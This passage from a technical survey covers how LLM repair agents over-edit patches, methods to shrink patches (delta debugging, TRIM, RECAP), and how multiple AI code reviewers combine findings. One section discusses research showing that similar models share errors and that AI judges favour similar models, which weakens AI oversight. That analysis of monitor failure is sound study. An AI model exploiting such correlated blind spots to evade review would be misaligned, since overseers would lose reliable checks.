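Models over-edit more when fixing some kinds of fault than others. Zhu and colleagues planted several kinds of fault in 400 short functions. Models did best on faults in list slice boundaries, such as `x[a:b]`, repairing 87 percent of them, but these repairs also contained the most excess editing. The researchers suspect that a small index error makes the surrounding code look unsafe, so the model adds checks around it.

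### The smallest patch that still meets the specification

Mathai and colleagues define the optimizer's goal formally. Let *P* be the agent's patch and *T* the task. Let D(*P*, *T*) be the set of patches that one can make by removing changes from *P* and that still perform *T* correctly. The minimal patch is then

P* = the patch in D(P, T) with the fewest added and deleted lines

and the excess is len(*P*) − len(*P\**). (The set should also include *P* itself, in case nothing can go.) This definition allows only deletion. Luo and colleagues define a broader task, in which the optimizer may return any shorter or simpler patch that meets the specification.

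Both versions are hard to solve exactly. A patch with 20 removable blocks has 2²⁰ possible subsets, so trying them all would take over a million test runs. More fundamentally, the optimizer has no complete specification to test against, only the issue report and an incomplete set of tests.

An invented patch shows why this matters. Suppose a server reads its port number from a configuration file as text, and the function `read_port` returns that text unchanged. The issue asks for a number and says that the function should reject invalid ports. The repairer writes this:

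```python
def read_port(value):
    if value is None:                # A
        return 80
    port = int(value)                # B
    if not 1 <= port <= 65535:       # C
        raise ValueError("not a valid port")
    return port
```

The only test checks that `read_port("8080")` returns 8080, so an optimizer that deletes everything the test doesn't need would remove both A and C. Removing A may well be an improvement, since nobody asked for a default port and one could hide a missing setting. But removing C creates an omission, because the server now accepts port 70000.

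Before each deletion, the optimizer can look for an input that the patch would handle differently without that code. For A the input is `None`, and for C it is `"70000"`. The optimizer then checks whether the issue specifies the correct behavior for that input. The issue covers C, so the optimizer keeps the check and ideally adds a test for it. The issue doesn't mention A, so the optimizer can propose the deletion and name the behavior that would change. If the checker has already listed requirements with concrete inputs, the optimizer should receive that list.

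Without such precautions, deletion often removes needed code. Goel and colleagues tried it on 2,495 of the passing patches, deleting any code block whose removal left the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passing. For this experiment, they counted a block as needed if it did something that the developers' fix also did. They deleted 67 percent of the unneeded blocks, but only 46 percent of the blocks they deleted were unneeded. Most of the wrong deletions removed behavior that no available test exercised, like the port check.

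After pruning, 89.1 percent of the patches still passed the hidden tests. However, 1,468 of the patches had a single code block, which the procedure never deleted. The roughly 270 failures must therefore have come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could shorten.

Goel and colleagues also asked models to justify every block of a finished patch and drop those they couldn't. In most cases, the model reviewed its own patches. It ran no tests, but 66 percent of the blocks it dropped were unneeded, and the deletions broke only 1.8 percent of the patches. But it found just 36 percent of the unneeded code. Deleting only the blocks that both methods selected removed even less of it, 27 percent, and 98.3 percent of the patches still passed. Since the team already has a working patch, a cautious optimizer that misses most of the excess seems better than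 a thorough one that breaks a quarter of the patches it shortens.

### Delta debugging and TRIM

Methods that delete changes and rerun tests build on *delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999 to find which of many changes had broken a program. The same idea can also be used to find which changes a fix needs. The procedure first tries to discard large parts of the patch, then tries smaller parts if that fails.

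Suppose a patch has eight blocks, and only blocks 3 and 4 are needed to pass the tests. Delta debugging splits the patch in half and tests blocks 1 to 4 alone. They pass, so it discards blocks 5 to 8 after one run. It then tests blocks 1 and 2, which fail, and blocks 3 and 4, which pass. It tests 3 and 4 separately, and both fail, so it keeps the pair. The search takes five runs, although eight blocks have 256 possible subsets. If the needed blocks had been 1 and 8, neither half would have passed, and the procedure would have needed many more runs with smaller pieces.

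The result is *1-minimal*, which means that no single remaining block can be removed without breaking the program. It isn't always the smallest possible patch. If an agent needlessly renamed a function and updated the one call to it, undoing either change alone would break the program, so both appear necessary even though they could safely be undone together.

*TRIM* reduces the number of test runs by using the repairer's working record. Edits that the agent made in the same attempt often depend on each other, so it makes sense to remove them together. The program works as follows:

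1. It replays the record and keeps only the edits that survive in the final patch, along with the points at which the agent ran its tests.
2. It groups the edits that the agent made between one test run and the next. Starting with the last group, it removes a group and runs the agent's tests. If they pass and the patch is shorter, the group stays out. Otherwise the program restores it.
3. It regroups the surviving edits by file and tries to remove each file's edits in the same way.
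4. It tries to remove each surviving edit individually.

In the kernel example, the first two groups can go, but the third has to stay because it contains the fix. Trying to remove its three edits one at a time eliminates two and leaves the three lines that match the developers' fix.

Sometimes an edit can be removed only after another one is gone. One version of *TRIM* therefore repeats each of steps 2 to 4 until a full pass removes nothing, which guarantees a 1-minimal set of edits. In the worst case, the number of test runs grows with the square of the number of edits. A faster version makes a single pass at each step, so the number of test runs grows only in proportion to the number of edits. The two versions produced identical patches 96.4 percent of the time, and the faster one used about 8 percent fewer test runs, so the guarantee hardly seems worth the extra runs.

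Mathai and colleagues tested the full version of *TRIM* on fixes written by four agents for 293 kernel faults. It removed between 17.9 and 32.9 percent of the changed lines, depending on the agent. For the agent with the largest reduction, delta debugging removed 31.5 percent, nearly as much as *TRIM*'s 32.9 percent, but needed about 5,200 test runs instead of 2,600. A kernel test takes around half an hour. *TRIM* needed at most 16 runs for one fault, or about eight hours, while delta debugging needed up to 43 runs.

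The test behind these kernel results is weak because it only runs a program that reproduces the crash. The optimizer can remove any code that isn't needed to stop that crash, including a check for a related error. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the shortened patches still matched the developers' fixes. For one agent, the number of matching patches that stopped the crash rose from 120 to 125, and for another it fell from 115 to 109. The researchers describe the worst loss as about 1 percent, which is its share of all 534 faults in the benchmark, but it is 5 percent of the 115 patches that had matched before shortening.

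On SWE-bench Verified, *TRIM* removed 20 percent of the lines that SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had changed in existing files, and it turned 18 patches into exact copies of the developers' fixes. Three of 330 patches stopped passing the hidden tests. Since *TRIM* shortened only about 93 of those patches, a fairer failure rate is 3 in 93, or about 3 percent.

That is far better than the quarter that broke in Goel and colleagues' pruning experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mathai and colleagues scored the patches using only the hidden tests that had failed before the fix, so they wouldn't have noticed damage to behavior that already worked. *TRIM* also removes whole edits, as the agent made them, while Goel and colleagues removed blocks of adjacent lines. A patch is less likely to pass the tests after losing a larger piece, so removing larger pieces leads to fewer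 mistakes but leaves more unnecessary code.

The main limit of *TRIM* is that its program can't remove part of an edit. If the agent wrote a fix and three needless checks in one edit, the program has to keep them all. Of the 433 successful kernel repairs, 140 consisted of a single edit, so the program had no shorter version to try.

### RECAP, a small model that rewrites patches

Luo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite the patch instead. Their system, *RECAP*, takes the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch, and returns a shorter patch. It can restructure code as well as delete it. For example, one patch handled four security settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks, and *RECAP* replaced them with a loop that did the same thing.

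The model inside *RECAP* is Qwen-3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. To train it, the researchers needed long patches paired with short ones, and they assembled 5,540 examples from several sources:

| Source | Examples | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 1,227 | A correct solution that rewrites much of the original | A correct solution that keeps more of it |
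| Mixed commits | 533 | A bug fix combined with unrelated changes | The bug fix alone |
| SWE-bench training tasks, for supervised training | 2,958 | A padded patch by GPT-5.2 | The developers' patch |
| SWE-bench training tasks, for preference training | 822 | A padded patch by GPT-5.2 | The developers' patch, paired with a worse attempt |

GPT-5.2 picked out developers' patches that were already concise. It then padded them as agents often do, for example by adding needless helper functions, handling cases one by one or reordering imports. It also wrote long patches from scratch. In 328 of the supervised examples, the input was the developers' own patch and the correct response was to leave it unchanged. Without these examples, a model might learn that every patch needs cutting.

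Training had two stages. In *supervised training*, the model learned to reproduce the short patch and Gemini 3 Flash's explanation of the changes, starting with the programming exercises and finishing with the harder SWE-bench tasks. The second stage used *direct preference optimization*, in which a model sees two answers to the same request and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer was the developers' patch, and the worse one was the model's own attempt when that was longer.

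A separate filter decides whether to use the model on a given patch. It has three settings:

- *Unconditional*: the model rewrites every patch. This is the default.
- *Judge-guided*: another language model first reads the patch. It sends apparently wrong patches to be rewritten, leaves correct and concise ones alone, and allows a correct but long patch to be rewritten only if the risk seems low.
- *Test-guided*: the model rewrites every patch, but the system keeps the new version only if it passes the tests. Otherwise it returns the original.

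*RECAP* was applied to the patches of four repair systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the results for the unconditional setting. Excess is how many more lines a patch changes, on average, than the developers' patch, so a negative figure means a smaller patch.

| Repair system | Excess before | Excess after | Solved before | Solved after | Correct patches broken | Wrong patches repaired |
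|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 17.6% | −9.9% | 254 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 690.9% | 24.7% | 333 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 133.4% | 5.1% | 354 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 126.6% | −2.9% | 359 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

The average excess fell from 242.14 to 4.24 percent, though SWE-agent's very large patches account for most of the starting figure. Three of the four systems solved more tasks than before, while the fourth, Moatless, solved four fewer.

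*RECAP* broke 93 of the 1,300 correct patches, or 7 percent, which is a serious problem for an optimizer. The benchmark score held up because *RECAP* also repaired 121 wrong patches. When the optimizer runs after the checker, many of the wrong patches should already be gone. The better the checker, the fewer patches *RECAP* can repair, but it can still break correct ones at the same rate.

The judge-guided filter reduced the number of broken patches only from 93 to 74. The test-guided filter reduced it to zero, and each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks than before. But the tests were evidently the same ones that decided whether a task was solved, so a solved task could never become unsolved. A team that has only its own tests can't expect the same results. The test-guided setting, followed by the second check on the shortened patch, would still be a sensible choice.

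The ablation shows what each training stage contributed, again as an average over the four systems:

| Version | Excess | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 242% | 325 |
| Qwen without the special training | 37% | 293 |
| With supervised training only | 15% | 276 |
| With supervised and preference training | 4% | 332 |

Supervised training made patches shorter but less often correct than those of the untrained model. Preference training reversed the loss in correctness and made the patches shorter still. Luo and colleagues say that the supervised model cut too much and that preference training taught it to cut less. This explanation doesn't fit the data very well, because the worse answers in the preference pairs were attempts that were longer than the developers' patches, and training against them should have encouraged more cutting. Perhaps preference training helped because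 it contrasted the model's own flawed attempts with fixes that worked.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to make small repairs to single functions. Supervised training worked on the kinds of faults in the training data but worked poorly on others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, produced smaller edits on new kinds of faults without harming general coding ability.

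### Why a request for a minimal patch is not enough

Luo and colleagues also tried simply giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same input as *RECAP* and asking it to shorten the patches. This reduced the average excess to 18 percent, but each repair system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks.

The other methods in the comparison lost between 49 and 217 tasks. The worst was a tool for separating mixed commits, which often removed code that the fix needed. Two methods trained to write small repairs lost 49 to 102 tasks, but they started each task from scratch instead of from a finished patch, so their results are a poor test of whether a model can shorten one.

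Access to tests doesn't solve the problem either. Mathai and colleagues gave an agent up to six hours to shorten each kernel patch and let it run the crash test while working. With Gemini 3 Flash, it removed between 2 and 13 percent of the changed lines, well below *TRIM*'s results. Depending on what the agent had to read, between 4 and 45 percent of its attempts were unusable because, for example, the crash came back or the patch grew. Failures were most common when the agent received only the working record and had to reconstruct the patch from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tried on one system's patches, removed about 10 percent at best. A stronger model might do better, but Mathai and colleagues reasonably describe shortening as a search problem. A model can only guess from reading a line whether the fix needs it, while a program can remove the line and check whether the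 tests still pass.

Among the 28 leaderboard systems, asking the repairer for a small patch at the start was not associated with less excess. Systems with an explicit instruction to keep patches minimal had an average excess of 209 percent, compared with 191 percent for those without one. This doesn't show that the instruction is useless, because the systems also differed in their models and in how often they revised a patch. Some developers may even have added the instruction because their system wrote such long patches.

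Zhu and colleagues asked models to fix the same functions with and without the instruction "keep as much of the original code as possible". The instruction reduced the share of code changed beyond the known minimal repair from 0.195 to 0.131 on average, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Edits were smaller with the instruction in all 50 combinations of model and settings.

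The instruction to change as little as possible is worth including, since adding it takes almost no effort. But it removed only about a third of the excess, even under favorable conditions, with functions averaging about ten lines and no repair needing to change more than two. In a large repository, it is often unclear how much code a fix needs to change, and the instruction could lead the repairer to leave out something necessary. A team that adds it should therefore also track the number of omissions.

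### Is a smaller patch easier to maintain?

People find smaller patches easier to review. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs for the same faults, without saying which model had written them. When a majority agreed, they preferred the repair with less excess editing 95 percent of the time. But the developers judged only how easy the patches were to read, and the functions were about ten lines long. Neither this experiment nor the studies of *TRIM*, *RECAP* and agents' unneeded edits tested whether the code would be easier to change a year later.

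An optimizer that tries only to reduce the line count would delete valuable tests early, because tests made up most of the extra edits in Goel and colleagues' data. When the researchers planted 1,962 artificial bugs in the agents' code, the tests that the agents had added caught 68 percent of them. Those tests also caught 23 percent of the bugs that the benchmark's hidden tests missed. An optimizer should therefore leave relevant tests alone and measure its success only on program code.

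Shorter code isn't always simpler. *RECAP* reduced the number of branches for all four systems, but another complexity measure, based on the number of operators and values, stayed well above the developers' level for SWE-agent and OpenHands. The loop that replaced four `if` blocks is probably easier to maintain, because a developer can add a fifth setting in one place, but a dense expression that replaces four clear lines may be harder to maintain.

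Sometimes the better fix is longer. On Google's payment screen, the repairer's faulty patch changed a single setting, while the developers' fix also had to edit each call that needed the new format. An optimizer that compared only length would have chosen the faulty patch.

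## Using several reviewers and combining their findings

A single checker misses many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on pull requests with known defects, and the strongest detected only about a third of them. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, detected 8.1 percent. A second review may find defects that the first missed, so GitHub and Anthropic now run several reviewers on the same patch. Extra reviewers help only if they miss different defects, and they also raise more false alarms, which a person or a program has to remove.

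### The arithmetic of independent reviewers

Suppose three reviewers look for one particular bug and err independently. If the patch has the bug, each reports it with probability 0.4, slightly better than the best agents in *CR-Bench-v2*. If the patch doesn't have it, each reports it anyway with probability 0.1.

All three then miss a real bug with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one reports it with probability 0.784. At least two report it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The same formulas give 0.271 and 0.028 for false reports. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patches, of which 200 have the bug.

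| What counts as a report | Real bug reported | False report | Real bugs found | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Any of the three | 0.78 | 0.27 | 157 | 217 | 42% |
| At least two of the three | 0.35 | 0.03 | 70 | 22 | 76% |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.001 | 13 | 1 | 94% |

Counting every report from three reviewers nearly doubles the number of bugs found, but most of the reports are then wrong. Requiring two of the three to agree removes most of the false alarms but finds slightly fewer bugs than one reviewer would alone. A majority vote raises the catch rate only if each reviewer catches more than half of the bugs. If each catches 60 percent, at least two of the three agree on a real bug 65 percent of the time. If each catches 8.1 percent, as Gemini Code Assist does, they would agree on about 2 percent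 of bugs. Voting among weak reviewers therefore reduces false alarms, but a team that wants to find more bugs needs another method.

The program can count the reviewers' verdicts on the whole patch or their votes for each finding. If three reviewers reject a patch for three different reasons, a program that counts verdicts rejects the patch, but one that counts findings drops all three objections because each has only one vote. Counting findings is usually better, because the repairer needs to know what to correct, and three unrelated objections may all be false.

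### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Real reviewers don't err independently, because some bugs are hard for all of them. At the extreme, three reviewers who always report the same things are no better than one. The catch rate stays at 0.4 and the false alarm rate at 0.1, whichever rule the program uses.

Most cases lie somewhere between. Suppose each reviewer catches easy bugs with probability 0.7 and hard ones with probability 0.1, and half of all bugs are hard. The average is still 0.4. Suppose also that one harmless patch in eight contains something misleading, which fools each reviewer with probability 0.8, and that the other harmless patches fool nobody. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1. The results for three reviewers change considerably:

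| How far errors coincide | Any of three: real / false | At least two: real / false |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.78 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.03 |
| Partly, as in the example | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.41 / 0.11 |
| Fully | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.10 |

In the middle row, voting removes no false alarms, because when one reviewer wrongly flags a patch, the others usually do too. Counting every report is the better rule here, since it adds few false alarms. Even with ten reviewers, some bugs would be missed. Ten independent reviewers would find 99 percent of the bugs, but ten reviewers with this mix of easy and hard bugs would find only 83 percent.

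John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured this effect in human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work separately from one specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

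Even the worst version gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and on some inputs as many as eight failed. One shared mistake was to compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. The versions failed together because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard, not because they had copied from each other.

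Language models have more in common than those students, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues (a different group from the Goel and colleagues who studied over-editing) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

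similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right 49 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.52. If they in fact agree on 76 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. (The published measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which is more precise than counting answers.)

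More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Both results weaken the case for adding a second strong model to get an independent review. However, the similarity results come from multiple-choice questions and older models, so they don't show how often current reviewers make the same errors on code.

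*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives the opposite impression for code. A small overlap is hard to interpret, even though it seems to strongly favor using several models. Two independent reviewers who each find 40 percent of the bugs would share only a quarter of their combined finds. False alarms reduce the overlap further because reviewers can be wrong in many different ways. Two lists could therefore differ because the models find different real bugs or because both lists contain many invented ones, and the only way to tell is to check the findings.

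GitHub, whose Copilot code review comments on proposed changes, ran a more informative comparison. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and combinations of the two on *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), its own benchmark of pull requests with known problems, at a budget of $3 per review. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. The best setup with one model caught 61.3 percent of critical bugs, and the best setup with both caught 66.2 percent.

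The budget was the same, so higher spending doesn't explain the extra 4.9 points. The mixed setup missed about an eighth fewer critical bugs than the best single-model setup, so the two models evidently miss somewhat different bugs. But the mixed setup still missed most of the bugs that the single-model setup did.

The comparison also favors mixing by design. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, relays GitHub's own explanation that the mixed setups include the single-model ones as special cases, so the best mixed score can never be lower. Only the size of the gap is informative. Choosing the best of more setups also tends to raise the score somewhat by luck, and a fair test would rerun the two winners on changes that GitHub hadn't used to choose them. Neither report gives the share of false alarms for the two setups, so the mixed one might also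 have raised more of them.

Running one model repeatedly gives less variety than using two models. In GitHub's illustration, a reviewer catches a bug with probability 0.6, so two independent runs would catch it 84 percent of the time and three runs 94 percent. 송 reports that in practice the benefit declines after the third run because each model has bugs that it rarely catches however often it runs. Part of that decline is arithmetic, since a fourth independent run could add only about four points to 94. But repeated runs can also all miss the same bug. When Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model only the issue and the Django patch, all five of its votes accepted the flawed guard.

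### Pooling, voting and verifying

The simplest way to combine findings is to pool them, removing duplicates and passing on the rest. This keeps every real bug the reviewers found, but also every false alarm. Pooling therefore works better when the findings go to a person, who can dismiss a bad comment in a few seconds, than when they go to a repairer that treats each objection as an instruction.

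With voting, the program counts how many reviewers reported each problem and drops those below a threshold. It has to recognize duplicates first, which is difficult because two reviewers rarely describe a bug in the same words. GitHub uses a single call to a language model for this step. If the model fails to match two descriptions of one bug, it splits their votes and the bug may fall below the threshold. If it merges two different complaints about the same line, the program wrongly counts them as agreement.

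An example from GitHub, which 송 describes in detail, shows what a threshold does. A pull request changes the code that keeps recently used product data in a *cache*, a temporary store. Three reviewers report three problems:

| Finding | Reviewers | Real? |
|---|---|---|
| The cache expects an expiry time in milliseconds, but the code passes seconds | 3 | Yes |
| After someone renames a product, the cache still returns the old data | 2 | Yes |
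| The program crashes if a product doesn't exist | 1 | No |

The third report is false because another file, which the pull request didn't change, already handles missing products. With a threshold of one vote, the program reports all three findings, so a third of its comments are wrong. With a threshold of two, it keeps both correct findings and drops the false one. With a threshold of three, it also drops the renaming bug.

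Voting gives the right result in this example because the false alarm happened to get the fewest votes. But the number of votes reflects how easy a problem is to notice, which is a poor guide to whether it is real. Suppose three reviewers read the Django guard, and only one tries the number 1, while the other two test a string and find nothing wrong. With a threshold of two votes, the program would discard the only correct finding. It is especially likely to discard omissions this way, because they are hard to spot.

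GitHub's alternative is another agent that reads all the findings, resolves conflicts between them and checks whether each one is correct. In the cache example, this agent can open the unchanged file, see that the program handles missing products, and drop the false alarm while keeping the reports of both bugs. GitHub says this gave better findings than voting in its experiments. It also takes longer and costs more, because the agent has to investigate every finding instead of only counting votes.

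The advantage can be large if the verifying agent is good. If the team pools the reports from the same three independent reviewers, and the agent confirms 90 percent of the real bugs but only 20 percent of the false reports, 141 real bugs and 43 false alarms remain across the 1,000 patches. About 76 percent of the reports are right, the same share as with a two-vote threshold, but the team finds twice as many bugs. If the agent instead confirms 80 percent of the false reports, 173 false alarms remain and most reports are wrong again.

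The value of verification therefore depends on whether the verifying agent can get information that the reviewers didn't have. If it rereads the same lines with the same model, it may make the same mistakes. It has a better chance of catching them if it can open other files, search for callers or run the code on the input described in a finding. Votes are still useful for deciding which findings to check first when the budget is limited.

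### Dividing the work among specialists

Reviewers can also differ in what they look for. One might look only for security holes and another only for broken edge cases. This could make their errors less similar even if they all use the same model, because each checks for things the others ignore. Hydra Reviewer, covered in the next section, uses 18 specialists.

Voting doesn't work well with specialist reviewers. If only one agent looks for security holes, a real hole will usually get a single vote, and a two-vote threshold would discard it. The program has to pool the specialists' findings and then verify them.

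Specialization also has a drawback, because only one agent looks for each kind of bug. Suppose three generalists each look for every kind of bug and independently catch 40 percent of them. Together they catch 78 percent. If each agent looks for only a third of the kinds, it has to catch 78 percent of the bugs in its own area for the group to do equally well. A narrow prompt may help a model that much on a well-defined type of bug, but probably not on all types. When the generalists miss some of the same bugs, as in the earlier example, the specialists need to catch only 62 percent. Dividing the work therefore makes more sense for reviewers that run on the same model, since they are more likely to miss the same bugs.

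A defect outside every specialist's area may get no attention. This could easily happen to omissions, so at least one agent should compare the patch with the issue's requirements.

### EviRepair's rule on agreement

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives agreement no weight. The system repairs security holes, often from only a short description. Under its rules, "agreement among agents is not evidence", and no agent may treat a claim as confirmed if only the original report supports it.

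The rules apply before anyone writes a patch. A coordinator reads the report and suggests where the hole might be. Three agents then work separately, without seeing one another's findings:

- One traces whether an attacker's input can reach the dangerous operation.
- One writes a program that triggers the fault, along with a check that distinguishes unsafe from safe behavior, and runs both on the original code.
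- One works out which inputs the fix must block and which legitimate uses must continue to work.

Each agent has to return evidence with its findings, such as a location in the code or a log. A reviewing agent checks whether the findings concern the same fault and cover the claims in the report, and reruns the triggering program. If something is missing, the reviewing agent names the failed check, and the coordinator sends only the responsible agent back to work. Claims that remain unconfirmed go to the repair stage labeled as such.

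After the repair, another reviewer reads the patch, the confirmed description of the fault and the results of the checks on the patched code. It doesn't see the repairer's reasoning. It may reject the patch even if all the checks pass, because the system wrote the checks itself and may have left something out.

The rule on agreement is too strong as a statement about probability. With the three independent reviewers from the start of this section, at least two report a bug about 13 times as often when it is real as when it isn't. The ratio for a single reviewer's report is only 4, so agreement is quite good evidence in that case. But in the example where errors partly coincide, the ratio for two agreeing reviewers is 3.6, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence than a single reviewer's report.

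A team seldom knows which of these cases it is in. *EviRepair*'s agents share a model, a report and the coordinator's suggestions, so if the report points to the wrong function, all three agents may repeat the mistake. When agents share this much, it seems sensible to require a check that the system can run. That rule is harder to apply to questions that no test can settle, such as whether existing callers may still pass 1 and 0 to Django, and agreement between agents doesn't settle those either.

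Shi and colleagues didn't test the rule by itself, but they did replace parts of the system with a single agent, using GLM-5.2 on 230 security faults. The full system fixed 168. It fixed 159 with one agent for diagnosis, 156 with one agent for repair, and 140 with one agent for both. Replacing both stages therefore lost 28 fixes, more than the separate losses of 9 and 12 combined. The researchers think this is because each stage checks its results independently, so one can catch an error that the other missed.

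That explanation is plausible, but the difference is only seven faults. The single agent's results also match those of OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, in every programming language tested. The single agent was therefore probably just OpenCode, which lacks much else besides the reviewers.

### GitHub's three tiers

GitHub sells its multiple reviewers in three tiers called Lite, Balanced and Max. The table combines the details from Pogorelec and 송.

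| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4, all GPT-5.6 Luna | 3, all GPT-6.1 Sol | 8, across three models |
| Combining | Voting | An agent running on GPT-6 Astra | An additional agent |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments that point to real issues | Below 75% | 75% | Below 75% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
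| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Tested on | 1.4 million pull requests, together with Balanced | 1.4 million pull requests, together with Lite | 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft |

Balanced catches more than Lite with fewer reviewers, so adding reviewers can't explain its higher catch rate. Balanced also uses a different model and verifies findings instead of counting votes, and either change could explain the four-point difference. The model was already the main difference when GitHub made the two tiers generally available and described Balanced as a deeper analysis by "a higher-reasoning model". GitHub introduced the arrangement with three reviewers and a combining model later, announcing it on November 6 in *Copilot code review* (2026).

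Max differs from Balanced in even more ways. It has more reviewers and a mixture of models, and GitHub tested it only on pull requests to its own and Microsoft's code, which may be easier or harder to review than those of outside customers. We therefore can't tell from its six-point lead over Balanced what the five extra reviewers contribute. The $3 experiment is better evidence on mixing models, because both setups at least reviewed the same changes on the same budget.

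The catch rates are also estimates because live pull requests, unlike benchmarks, don't come with a complete list of bugs. GitHub can count only the bugs that a reviewer or a later event revealed, so the true rates may be lower. Precision is easier to measure because it requires judging only the comments the tool made. At 75 percent precision, one in four comments from the most precise tier doesn't point to a real issue.

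Prices rise much faster than catch rates. Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite, and a later section works out the cost per extra bug caught. GitHub recommends Lite for checks during development and Max for a final pass before merging. It has also introduced an Adaptive setting, which adjusts the depth of the review to each pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass. The repair loop could work similarly, using a cheap reviewer in every round and the expensive group only on patches the cheap one has accepted.

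### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026 after using it internally for months. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank the bugs by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of issue, and the verification step checks their findings against how the code behaves. The program then removes duplicates and attaches each remaining finding to the relevant line.

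Large or complex changes get more agents than trivial ones. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. That is more than GitHub's Max costs, although the two companies' customers may submit pull requests of very different sizes. The product never approves or blocks a change, so a person makes that decision.

A team can also set its own standard of proof in a file of review instructions. One example in the documentation requires any claim about behavior to cite a file and line, and rules out "an inference from naming". This is a simpler version of the evidence requirement in *EviRepair*. It would help when a reviewer assumes that a function validates its input because of its name, but a reviewer can still cite the code accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

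In one case, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed. In another, the agents examined a change to TrueNAS, a storage system, and found an older bug in neighboring code that kept erasing stored encryption keys. That bug was worth reporting, but it was a bad reason to reject the patch, which hadn't caused it. Code Review labels such bugs as pre-existing. A checker in a repair loop should do the same, or the repairer may start fixing things nobody asked it to fix.

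Anthropic also reported that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after it introduced the system. Internally, 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines get findings, with an average of 7.5, compared with 31 percent and an average of 0.5 for those under 50 lines. These figures measure how much the reviewers comment, and a tool that comments on most pull requests will raise the share with comments whether or not it finds more bugs.

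Engineers mark less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but some of the findings they don't mark may also be incorrect. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable to GitHub's 75 percent precision, which means that a quarter of the comments were wrong.

In the public version, developers can optionally rate each finding with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer who thinks a finding is wrong can also close the discussion without rating it, or ignore the comment and merge the change. If the internal figure comes from similar ratings, findings dismissed in these ways count as "not marked incorrect".

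Suppose the system makes 1,000 findings and developers rate 100 of them, giving 9 a thumbs-down. That is 0.9 percent of all findings but 9 percent of the rated ones. If 300 of the unrated findings were also wrong, the published figure would still be 0.9 percent. The rated findings aren't a random sample either, since people may be more likely to rate a comment when it is particularly useful or annoying. Some developers will also accept a false finding and change code that was fine.

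Even if every finding were judged correctly, the 1 percent would be the share of reports that are wrong, while the false alarm rate in the arithmetic above is the share of harmless patches that draw a report. To calculate that rate, someone would have to identify the pull requests that had no bugs and count how many of them received findings anyway. The 1 percent also doesn't measure how many bugs Code Review missed.

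Measuring precision properly takes a lot of work. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) evaluates several reviewers, including the review command built into Claude Code, on 200 real pull requests. More than 80 senior engineers checked the benchmark's 1,505 reference comments in three rounds. A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that match a reference comment, and its recall is the share of the reference comments that it found. With this method, ignored comments no longer count as correct, but a comment about a real bug counts as wrong if the bug isn't on the list. A team that only wants to know how much to trust its own reviewers can avoid both problems by having engineers judge a random sample of the findings, including those that nobody rated.

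## Whether separate reviewers beat a single agent

A reviewer that finds real bugs can still be a poor use of money, because the same money could pay for a second repair attempt or a stronger model. Most of the gains described in earlier sections don't show which of these is best. *SIADAFIX*, for example, solved 17 more tasks with its checker than without it, but it also made more model calls with the checker.

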